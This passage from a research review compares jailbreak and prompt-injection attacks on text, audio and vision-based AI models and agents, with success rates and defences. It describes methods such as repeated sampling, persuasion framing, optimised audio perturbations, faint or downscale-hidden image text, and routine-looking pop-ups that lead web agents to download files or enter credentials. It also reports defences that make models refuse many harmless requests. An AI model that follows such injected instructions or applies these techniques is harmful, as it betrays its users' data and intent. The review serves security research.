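where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. A minority of requests with tiny success rates held the average back. The small open model Llama 3 8B had no such minority, since every request eventually worked on it, and its average rose faster. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but the practical point doesn't depend on its exact shape: a 2% average over many requests is a poor basis for predicting what 100 tries will do.

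Repeated attempts are also not independent if a model always gives the same reply to the same input, and asking again then achieves nothing. But many systems pick each word partly at random, so repetition alone can work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 harmful requests on Llama 2-7B, an old open model. The model answered none of them when asked once. Each request was then repeated 100 times with the same wording. A language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, while a cruder check that looked only for refusal phrases found one for 100%.

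Even the 50% may be too high, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake when there are more tries. A judge that mislabels 1% of harmless replies as successes has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success among 100 of them.

A skilled attacker may beat the formula by learning from failures. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company built to test its browser agent. The attacker drafts a malicious text, runs it against a simulated agent, and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the text. It repeats this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who don't see the agent's full reasoning.

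Failed attempts can also raise suspicion. An employee who receives forty fake letters from the auditors will probably phone the auditors to check. The attacker can avoid this by testing letters on her own copy of the same assistant and sending only one that works.

### One stream for instructions and data

A search of this kind would find much less if assistants followed instructions only from their users. Conventional software can enforce such a rule. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares language models with databases that use the query language SQL. Attackers have long made such databases run SQL commands by typing them into web forms. Developers prevent this by sending the database its command and the visitor's entry separately, so that it can never interpret the entry as a command.

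Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that a less privileged outsider can get it to use its powers for them. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

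Developers label each part of the sequence as coming from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside source such as a web page, and they train the model to treat outside material as information, not orders. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models go by these labels. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. The training passages were identical except for the label, so the classifiers had nothing else to learn from. They then relabelled users' messages from real conversations as outside material. In four open models, the classifiers still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, because the way they were written outweighed the label.

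Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a private file. Over 1,000 attempts, they kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly. The same effect might help an attack written like a colleague's email request, but the experiment doesn't test that directly. The wording that registered most strongly announced that the user was speaking, which would seem strange to a person reading the page.

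Better labels would solve only part of the problem. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test of whether a model separates instructions from data. An unrelated instruction is placed in either the instruction part or the data part of the input, and a good model follows it only in the instruction part. But a user who tells her assistant to deal with her inbox wants it to act on some of the requests there. The fake auditors' letter contains a request that real auditors might make. A model could correctly classify the letter as outside material and still have to decide whether its user would want the request carried out.

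### What a request seems to be for

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the attack may not rely on confusion about who is speaking. The user can instead disguise the purpose of the request. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the training examples cover only some of the ways people can ask.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises because a model also learns to follow instructions and continue text naturally, which lets an attacker word a request so that refusing would go against that training. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns to understand many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Their example is text in a computer encoding, which would be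 a machine-only input. A request inside a story or a lesson plan is readable to people but may also lie outside the training examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes claims of educational or research purpose under competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. The two explanations overlap, and a successful attack rarely shows which one was responsible.

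Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are long out of date, but some much newer models still respond strongly to framing. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to write misleading replies, such as personal attacks on the speaker or changes of subject, to 80 claims. It kept the claims the same and varied the stated purpose of the request. The table gives the refusal rates of the two models that often refused.

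| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Examples for a debate coach's students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Help for a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Open intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |

The refusal rate varied little between claims, from 19.3% to 30.3% when averaged over all models and framings. The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, almost never refused under any framing.

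Not every answer to the debate coach should count as a failure. In 89% to 99% of replies under that framing, the models named the fallacy they were demonstrating, as a coach would want. A request's purpose affects how harmful it is, and a model that ignored purpose would have to refuse teachers as well as propagandists. But the person asking also supplies the purpose, and the model usually cannot check it.

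Rewording a request can also change what the attacker gets. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. Of these, 263 were no longer refused. An attacker who needed working instructions may have gained little from the explanations, so a fall in refusals does not by itself measure harm.

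### Social engineering in an email

The most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to visiting AI agents. As models became better at ignoring such orders, attackers began to supply a believable context.

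OpenAI's example is an email that external researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and lists several routine tasks. One task is to look up an employee's details and submit them to what the email presents as a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new-employee process. That figure comes from one email and one unusually broad request, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

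The email may not count as human-plausible either. It says the AI assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles, which an attentive employee might find odd. The employee may also never have seen the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* describes a 2025 attack on the same ChatGPT feature, in which researchers at the security company Radware used white text or microscopic fonts to hide commands in an email. If the restructuring email's text was hidden the same way, it was a hidden instruction written like an ordinary letter.

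OpenAI compares recognising such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. An honest colleague could have written nearly the same words as the restructuring email, so a filter can't determine from the text whether the meeting took place, whether the sender works for the company or who runs the "compliance system".

People do badly under similar conditions. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, cites a meta-analysis of 206 experiments in which people judged statements as true or false without aids or training. They were right 54% of the time and recognised only 47% of the lies. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* cautions that this average comes from experiments in which people had to rely on the speaker's behaviour and couldn't use evidence, motive or the content of what was said. More than two dozen later experiments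 using other approaches reported much better results. An employee who can telephone the supposed sender is therefore in a much better position than a filter that sees only the email.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Some of the tactics that work on people also work on models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, flattery and shared identity, on three models over 126,000 conversations. The models complied with requests for help in making regulated drugs 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% with it. In one comparison reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, changing only who was supposedly asking raised one model's compliance from 6% to 66%.

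Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up these habits from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and favour their own group, and that training on human feedback then strengthens them. They present this as the most plausible explanation but do not claim to have shown it. The effect was smaller than in their earlier study of an older model, but that study also used an easier request.

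Other tactics that work on people work less consistently on models. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request that they expect to be refused, then makes a smaller one. In the original field experiment, this raised people's compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan tried it on nine models with requests for unflattering opinions about institutions. Claude Opus 5's compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, much as people's did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. An attacker therefore couldn't rely on human psychology research to predict how a particular model would respond.

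Models can also accept reasons that would persuade nobody. Ye and colleagues gave models harmful requests along with text that imitated the models' own private reasoning and justified answering. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers kept the arguments but removed the imitation of the models' style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have responded much more to the apparent source of the argument than to its quality.

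Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that language models also differ from people in lacking the reflex to stop and reconsider when something seems off. If a customer asks a drive-through worker for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker knows what the job normally involves, notices that the request is odd and can ask the boss. The essay concedes that people are far from safe, citing a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

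Repeated attempts widen the difference between a person and a model. A worker who has just turned down a suspicious request will be on guard for the next one, but a model often starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so the attacker can simply try again. Many companies may also run the same model, and a message that works on one company's assistant has a good chance of working on another's.

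## Which kind of attack works better on systems that listen?

An attacker can mislead a voice assistant by saying something persuasive or by altering a recording in a way that only the machine registers. Researchers have reported success rates above 90% for both approaches. But the studies used different models, levels of access and definitions of success, and they rarely compared the two approaches directly.

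### From bursts of noise to ordinary speech

The first targets were speech recognisers, programs that turn speech into text. Attackers targeted them with the noise-like voice commands that Gilmer and colleagues cite. People couldn't understand these commands but would easily notice them. According to *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Carlini and Wagner found a less conspicuous method in 2018. They altered harmless speech so that a recogniser transcribed it as a malicious command.

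Other researchers hid commands in songs, hoping that the music would mask them. Travers and colleagues played samples of one such attack to people who had minimal training in what to listen for, and these listeners judged the samples abnormal in 93.7% of cases. Untrained people with no reason for suspicion would probably have caught fewer. Travers and colleagues then designed an attack that aims to sound plausible and evade automated checks. Online raters found its samples less suspicious than those of earlier attacks that aimed only to be imperceptible. However, the attack needed white-box access, and the researchers found such samples hard to produce without it.

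An attacker can also change only how the words sound. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which changing the speed, pitch, accent or emotion of speech affected whether a model refused a request. A listener still understands every word of a fast or high-pitched voice, so the input is human-plausible if both the request and the voice seem ordinary for the setting. An openly harmful request remains an overt attack, whatever the voice sounds like.

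Tone of voice matters more now that many assistants use audio-language models, which process sound directly. Older assistants transcribe speech and pass only the text to a language model, so the speaker's tone never reaches it.

### Ten open models

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues also compared several spoken attacks under the same conditions. They turned 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, into synthetic speech and sent them to ten openly available audio-language models. The attacker had black-box access.

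For three of the attacks, a language model reworded each request before the synthetic voice read it out, making it a conventional jailbreak that tells the target model to disregard its rules, a role-play, or one item in a list of unrelated harmless tasks. In the other two, the attacker tried 20 versions of each request, varying either the speaking style or ordinary audio effects such as speed, pitch, noise and echo, and needed only one version to work.

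The table gives average success rates over the ten models, first without a defence and then with each of two defences. The times are for one request without a defence.

| Attack | Tries | No defence | Input filter | Warning prompt | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Conventional jailbreak | 1 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 |
| Role-play (narrative framing) | 1 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 |
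| Request among harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 |
| Best of 20 speaking styles | 20 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 |
| Best of 20 signal changes | 20 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1 | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | – |

Speaking styles succeeded more often than narrative framing, but they were given 20 tries per request and narrative framing only one. The first of the 20 was always the plain request in the default voice, which is not an attack and could be expected to succeed about 7% of the time. Feng and colleagues did not run the matching experiment, with 20 different role-plays per request.

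Narrative framing also took much less computing time per success. Dividing the time per request by the success rate gives about 32 seconds for narrative framing, 163 for speaking styles and 262 for signal changes. An attacker who stopped at the first success would do somewhat better than the last two figures suggest, but would still send many more failed requests than one using narrative framing, and a provider could notice them.

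"Speaking style" is also a loose description of what changed. Each version combined one of ten languages with an accent, an emotion, an age, a gender and a speaking rate, and only 283 of the 2,000 clips were in English. Much of the effect may come from translation, since a model may have learned to refuse a request in English but not in Korean. Feng and colleagues list the features of the successful clips but caution that the list does not show which features made them succeed.

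Success rates also varied widely between models. Narrative framing succeeded on 5% of requests with Audio Flamingo 3 and 86% with Voxtral Small. It worked better than the 20 speaking styles on three of the ten models, including the two largest, Voxtral Small and Qwen3-Omni. With only ten models, this is weak evidence that larger models are relatively more vulnerable to narrative framing.

### What the two defences cost

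The input filter, VoiceShield, is a classifier that blocks spoken requests it classifies as malicious. It stopped nearly all the conventional jailbreaks and more than half of the successful role-plays, but had almost no effect on the speaking-style attacks. This may be because it works poorly on languages other than English, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of language from that of the other features.

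The warning prompt instructs the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally. It brought the success rates of both leading attacks down to just under 10% overall, but sometimes raised them on individual models. Requests hidden among harmless tasks went from 39% to 50% success on Voxtral Small, and the speaking styles went from 12% to 22% on the small model MOSS-Audio-4B.

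Both defences made the models refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate rose from 17.1% to 30.7% with the filter and to 46.1% with the warning prompt, even though the prompt told the models to answer such requests. Some of the harmless requests touch on subjects such as drugs or fraud, so the rate for everyday questions would probably be lower. Still, a company would be unlikely to keep a prompt that made its assistant refuse nearly half of these requests.

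Feng and colleagues did not test optimised imperceptible perturbations. They changed the signal with randomly chosen, ordinary audio effects, and a random change usually affects a model far less than a computed change of the same size. The 22.3% is therefore not an estimate of what machine-only attacks can do. They also did not measure how natural the clips sounded or whether a listener would find them suspicious. In every type of attack they tested, a person who understood the language could hear the harmful request. The experiment compares ways of speaking to a model, and its results cannot be used to rank human-plausible inputs against machine-only ones.

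### Does tone of voice help?

Yu, Jin and colleagues looked more closely at delivery in *Now You Hear Me* (2026). They took jailbreak texts from DeepInception, an existing method that wraps a harmful request in stories within stories. A synthetic voice read the texts neutrally and in five styles based on research into persuasion, such as authoritative, warm and playful. They tested the recordings on GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni.

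In the headline result, attacks on GPT-4o Realtime using one set of requests succeeded 40.0% of the time as written text and 66.7% as speech. Part of that gain came from reading the text aloud, since a neutral voice reached 47.3%. The rest came from using a warm voice, the best of five styles, which was picked after the results were in. The warm voice did slightly worse than the neutral one on another set of requests. Averaged over three sets, the five styles each succeeded between 53.6% and 56.7% of the time on GPT-4o Realtime, compared with 48.1% for the neutral voice. An attacker who had to choose a style in advance could therefore expect a gain of five to nine percentage points over the neutral voice. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the neutral voice succeeded 87.3% of the time, and the styles ranged from 84.8% to 89.3%.

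Tone had very little effect without the story. When Yu and colleagues read out bare harmful requests, an urgent voice raised success from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. They describe this as an increase of up to 30%, but across 300 requests it amounts to about two extra successes on GPT-4o Realtime and four on Gemini.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, even the best speaking style succeeded less often than text on all three sets of requests. On the largest set, speech succeeded 84.6% of the time and text 98.9%. The model wasn't being more careful with speech, since only 13% of the failures were refusals. In the other failures, it broke off early, repeated itself endlessly, or did both. Styled speech still beat neutral speech, but the study gives two success rates for the neutral voice on the same set of requests, 56.2% and 80.3%, so the gain is either 28 points or 4.

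Yu and colleagues also report beating AdvWave, an attack best known for optimising sound directly. On Gemini, success rose from 89.6% with AdvWave to 98.3% with their styles added. The experiment doesn't support their conclusion that delivery works better than direct acoustic perturbation. With black-box access, AdvWave cannot compute a perturbation from the model's gradients, so a language model rewrote the jailbreak text over 30 rounds and a synthetic voice read it out. The experiment therefore compared spoken jailbreaks in a standard voice with spoken jailbreaks in a voice chosen anew each round.

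The two commercial models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. The study is reasonable evidence that delivery could make a spoken jailbreak more effective on those models, but weak evidence about current ones. It provides no evidence about how speech compares with an optimised signal.

### Harmful answers from harmless questions

WhisperInject, the weather-question attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, has two stages, and both need white-box access. The first alters a spoken harmful request until the model produces a harmful answer. The second alters the weather question until the model responds to it with a similar harmful answer.

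The attack works better when the harmful answer it aims for was written by the model under attack. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 87.0% of attacks succeeded with the model's own answers as targets, compared with 65.2% with another model's answers. On Phi-4-Multimodal, the rates were 69.6% and 17.4%. A jailbreaker would gain little from this attack, because the first stage already produces a harmful answer. It would be more useful to someone who wants another person's assistant to say something harmful.

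Across five open models, average success on JailbreakBench was 46%, 59% or 75%, depending on which of three automated judges scored the answers. The alterations are large, since each value in the recording can change by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The altered clips scored about 0.70 on a standard measure of intelligibility, where 1 is best. Five listeners who hadn't been told the phrases identified the words in all 66 clips they heard, but the clips contained only two phrases, and repetition probably made them easier to recognise. According to the study, the distortion may be noticeable.

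The researchers also processed finished attack clips in common ways and retested them without adapting the attack. The table shows success rates on 23 requests, so each request accounts for about four percentage points.

| Model | Unprocessed | MP3 (128 kbps) | AAC (128 kbps) | Resampled to 8 kHz | Mild added noise (20 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 70% | 70% | 57% | 43% | 74% |
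| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87% | 26% | 65% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78% | 35% | 70% | 17% | 52% |

MP3 compression at a good quality setting removed most of the attack's success on the Qwen models but none of it on Phi-4. Resampling to 8 kHz, the rate traditional telephone lines use, reduced its success on every model. Defenders therefore can't rely on compression alone, and attackers can't count on the attack still working after someone else's software has processed the recording.

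### Hidden signals that hijack an assistant

Chen and colleagues call their reverberation attack AudioHijack. They optimised each clip against 100 user instructions so that it would work whatever the user asked, then tested it on 100 others. Average success ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour on 13 open models, though the attack did much worse on SpeechGPT, an early model with a small vocabulary of sounds.

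The attack also worked on three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, because both companies publish open models closely related to the ones they sell. The clips made the agents misuse tools, for example to send an email, in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. The agent with the 41% rate shares only its audio encoder with the attacked model, and phishing links got through on it just 14% of the time. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers used only clips that had already worked on the open models, though an attacker could select clips the same way.

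The evidence on audibility comes entirely from calculations, with no human listeners. The AudioHijack clips scored 3.16 against their echoing reference copies on PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for a more conventional perturbation. Chen and colleagues left out attacks that hide beneath a recording's masking threshold, arguing that simple filtering removes them.

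Hiding a 15-second signal in a one-minute recording took 32 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards, and hiding it in a ten-minute recording took 107 minutes. The success rate fell from 97% in the one-minute recording to 58% in the ten-minute one because more ordinary sound interfered with the signal. Doubling the signal's length brought the rate back up to 89%.

Several defences did poorly. A prompt with examples of injected commands lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to check its own answers for injection, it caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. An established detector, which compares the model's output before and after resampling, filtering and similar processing, did little better than chance. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often the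 attack still worked after such processing, or after MP3 compression.

Monitoring the model's internal attention worked better. AudioHijack shifts attention from the user's instruction to the recording, and a simple classifier for detecting this shift caught 93% of attacks, with 98% of its alarms correct. When an adaptive attacker made the shift smaller, the classifier caught only 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. Voxtral Mini also had a modest protection of its own: it often prompted the user to confirm before it sent an email. This held the success rate of a two-step calendar theft to 59%, compared with 83% and 95% on two other models.

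### How fragile is an optimised signal?

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) analyzes a single attack, AdvWave-P. Unlike AdvWave in black-box use, AdvWave-P is a true perturbation. It uses white-box access to add a small signal to a spoken harmful request, changing each value by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.2 for WhisperInject on the same scale. On the open model Qwen2-Audio, this raised the success rate from 0.8% to 76.7% over 520 requests. The harmful request remains audible, so the attack hides at most the added signal, and the study does not measure whether people can hear it.

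Chen, Kim and colleagues divided the signal into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time. Removing any one band cut the attack's success rate to between 5% and 29%. Turning the whole signal down enough to remove the same amount of energy left the rate at 75% to 79%. The attack therefore seems to depend on the parts of the signal working together. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a slight overall reduction changes the waveform much less than removing a band does.

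A filter may not stop the attack. The researchers removed frequencies only from the attacker's signal and left the speech intact. A real filter cannot do this because it receives the two mixed together. An attacker who knows which frequencies will be removed can also optimise the signal without them. In a trial with 20 requests, signals confined to about half the frequencies, chosen at random, still succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for an unrestricted signal.

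The attack has other weaknesses that matter more to someone without access to the target. It did not transfer in either direction between Qwen2-Audio and a second open model, LLaMA-Omni. When the researchers restarted the model and ran the attack again, success fell from 84% to 32% for a version with a smaller limit on the signal (0.005) and from 76% to 40% for one with a larger limit (0.02). The cause is unknown. The researchers did not test MP3 or similar compression.

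### Playing an attack through the air

All three machine-only attacks went to the models as digital files, and none of the studies played a clip through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone. Playback would change the waveform because the loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the room adds echo, and the microphone picks up other sounds. WhisperInject became less effective after resampling and mild noise, which suggests that playback would weaken it considerably. AudioHijack's signal already resembles an echo, but a real room would add a different one, and the effect is hard to guess.

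Attackers can prepare for these changes by optimising a signal under many simulated rooms and noises, much as Jia and colleagues did for images with brightness and colour. Feng and colleagues mention work by Sadasivan and colleagues that takes this approach to audio. The extra robustness may make the signal easier to hear, since it usually needs to be stronger to work in a noisy room.

Ordinary speech should have a clear advantage here, because a voice assistant has to understand people across a room to be useful. There is little direct evidence. Feng and colleagues also used only digital files. Yu and colleagues had people record 20 of their jailbreak texts, so their test included a human voice and a microphone. Recordings in the authoritative style succeeded 55% of the time on GPT-4o and 70% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 50% and 60% for the written texts. With 20 texts, those differences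 amount to one and two successes.

Many attacks don't depend on playback. If a user gives an assistant a podcast file to summarise, the attacker needs only to have tampered with that file, although her changes must survive compression if a website re-encodes what she uploads. But success with a digital file is weak evidence that an attack would work on a smart speaker in someone's kitchen.

### What the studies have compared

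The Feng and WhisperInject experiments both tested Phi-4-Multimodal on the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Narrative framing succeeded 20% of the time and the best of 20 speaking styles 53%. WhisperInject succeeded 34% of the time according to one judge and 73% according to the other two, so whether the machine-only attack beat the speaking styles depends on the judge. Narrative framing used a single black-box query, while WhisperInject used white-box access and up to 1,000 rounds of optimisation for each clip.

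*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reproduces a closer comparison by AdvWave's developers, who ran several attacks on Qwen2-Audio with the same 520 requests and the same judge. Plain spoken requests succeeded 1.5% of the time. Nonsense strings from a program called GCG succeeded 6.9% of the time when spoken, and spoken jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a program that writes readable text, succeeded 72.3% of the time. AdvWave's optimised sound reached 88.4%, 16 points above the readable jailbreaks, but its own developers ran the test and gave it full (white-box) knowledge of the target. An attacker without that knowledge would have had to use words, and the readable jailbreaks succeeded about ten times as often as the nonsense strings.

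These are all jailbreaks. For prompt injection through sound, where stealth matters most, none of the five studies compares the two kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues rejected adding a spoken instruction to a recording, partly because the user would hear it. But a user can hear a sentence without suspecting it. If a participant in a recorded meeting asks for the notes to go to an outside address, both the other participants and the assistant may treat the request as routine. These experiments don't show how often that would work compared with an attack optimised for an hour on two graphics cards.

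## Which kind of attack works better on systems that see?

An AI agent that browses the web for its user works largely from screenshots. An attacker can mislead it with a pop-up that anyone could read or a product photograph with altered pixels. In late 2026, researchers reported average success rates of about 92% for both methods. Altering the photographs required full access to the model's parameters, which the pop-ups did not need. But a pop-up has to appear over the page the agent is visiting, while a photograph only has to appear in a seller's own listing.

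### From invisible pixels to ordinary pop-ups

Visual attacks range from imperceptible pixel changes to readable messages. An attacker usually computes the imperceptible changes by projected gradient descent, either with white-box access to the target or on open models in the hope that the changes will transfer. This can take little computation. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes an attack on the pictures an agent keeps in its long-term memory, in which optimising one picture against three open image encoders takes 10 to 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

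An attacker can hide text in a picture so that it appears only when the picture is shrunk. Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Resizing software typically calculates each new pixel from a few old ones, so the attacker can adjust those few until the small version spells out an instruction, while the full-size picture still looks normal or nearly normal. The attacker needs to know or guess the resizing method, but not the model's parameters. The security company Trail of Bits described such an attack on commercial AI systems in August 2025 (cited in Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*).

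Faint text is simpler because the attacker needs only a way to put it on a page or in a picture. An agent that sees only a screenshot can't read white letters on a white page, so the attacker picks a colour close enough to the background that people miss the text but the model can still read it. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 report by the browser company Brave that faint text in screenshots could carry instructions to the AI browser Comet.

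An adversarial patch is a limited area of a picture that the attacker may change as much as she likes. She optimises the area, usually with white-box access, and can print it and place it in front of a camera. People typically see a meaningless, garish square, so the patch is an unintelligible input.

Other attacks make visible changes meant to look natural, such as recolouring a wall. In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls one advertisement on a trusted web page. An image generator redraws the advertisement, guided by the agent's gradients, so the attack needs white-box access. The attack then further alters the darkest 30% of pixels, where people are less likely to notice changes. A recoloured or redrawn picture is human-plausible only if viewers accept it as ordinary.

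A pop-up that asks the visitor to sign in again shows all of its wording. The attacker needs a place to display it, such as an advertising slot, but doesn't need access to the model. Legible words in images can also help with jailbreaks. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) found that some models refused nearly all harmful requests typed as text but often answered them when part of the request appeared in an image.

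### Pop-ups with a concealed destination

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues released AdaptiveVPI, a set of 360 web pages for testing agents and their defences. Half the pages are for computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot and click on positions in it. The other half are for browser-use agents, which also receive a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and text boxes.

Each page shows a screenshot of one of ten real websites, such as Amazon or the BBC, with a pop-up on top. Each of the six pop-ups asks for something routine, such as a security check, a new sign-in or permission to send notifications. Its button starts a file download or opens either the attacker's sign-in page or a page that asks for permission. The agent is working on a harmless task from its user, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. The researchers count a compromise if the agent requests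 the file, types anything into the sign-in form or grants the permission before a defence stops it.

The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works but not its internal parameters. A language model rewrites the pop-up, tries it on the defended agent and uses the feedback to write the next version, for up to ten rounds. It may change the wording and the background, but not the button's destination. The researchers then test the chosen page three more times. They test 11 defence configurations on the browser-use agent and 10 on the computer-use agent.

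| Compromise rate | Browser-use agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pop-ups, no defence | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Fixed pop-ups, average over the defences | 81.4% | 78.2% |
| Refined pop-ups, average over the defences | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The fixed pop-ups compromised about nine in ten undefended runs without any testing on the target. Most defences hardly changed that rate, so refinement could add little. Refinement mattered more where a defence had worked. One screenshot detector had reduced the rate on the browser-use agent to 15.9%, and refinement raised it to 80.6%.

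Routine wording made the pop-ups much harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues also tried pop-ups from an earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench, which openly state the malicious task. On the browser-use agent, four defences reduced the compromise rate for these pop-ups from 35.1% to zero. With the same four defences, the rate for the fixed AdaptiveVPI pop-ups was still between 15.9% and 88.7%. The starting rate for the explicit pop-ups was low partly because some required several steps that the agent rarely finished.

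A genuine sign-in notice and a fake one can look identical on screen. A detector retrained on the new pop-ups blocked every attack with the fixed pop-ups, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups shown to the computer-use agent and 77% of those shown to the browser-use agent.

The attack is partly machine-only because only the browser software processes the button's address, which makes the click harmful. The address is in the page's code, and neither the screenshot nor the agent's list of buttons shows it. The visible text persuades the agent to click, and that part of the attack is human-plausible if people would accept it. A person who inspected the link could catch the attack even if the wording seemed fine.

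Both kinds of agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Pages that worked against this model also compromised agents based on two other open models in 84% to 95% of runs on average, but the study did not test the leading commercial agents. A keyword check kept the rewritten pop-ups on topic, but no human raters judged whether they looked ordinary. Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel-level perturbations, so AdaptiveVPI cannot show whether a pop-up works better than an altered picture.

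### Altered pictures in a shop listing

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes an altered-picture attack called WebMirage. The attacker, who might be a seller or a tutor, controls one thumbnail on a page of similar listings and wants the agent to click on her listing instead of the one it would otherwise choose. She computes the picture using white-box access to the agent's code and model, with an $\epsilon$ of 16/255, but she cannot alter the running agent or the rest of the page.

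Agents often refer to items by number, as in "click 21", and the numbers change whenever the page reorders its listings. A picture optimised to produce "click 21" is useless once the attacker's listing becomes number 14. WebMirage therefore rebuilds the page repeatedly during optimisation, each time moving the listing, giving it new neighbours and updating the target number. It also ignores the parts of the model's reply that the agent's software throws away, such as the explanation for a click. This reduced the number of tokens the attack had to control by 87.4% on average.

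Han and colleagues compared WebMirage with three earlier attacks on 2,250 tasks, using six open models. They used only tasks on which the agent chose a different listing when it was not under attack, and counted a success only if the agent clicked the attacker's listing. In the table, SeeAct and WebVoyager are general web agents. The other two agents come from the VisualWebArena test environment and differ in how the software describes the page to the model.

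| Attack | Method | SeeAct | WebVoyager | VisualWebArena, text list | VisualWebArena, numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Adds a command to the listing's text | 6.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| VWA-Adv | Alters the picture to change how the model describes it | 14.5% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Chameleon | Alters the picture to produce one fixed command | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
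| WebMirage | Alters the picture to produce whichever command selects the listing | 90.0% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

WebMirage's average success rate is 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the best of the earlier attacks. The gap partly reflects the design of the test, because Han and colleagues adapted the earlier attacks to a new task and Chameleon's fixed command is wrong whenever the numbering changes. The figures in the table also come from page layouts used to optimise WebMirage. On home-services sites, which often use small thumbnails, WebMirage's success rate with SeeAct was only 69% to 80%, depending on the model.

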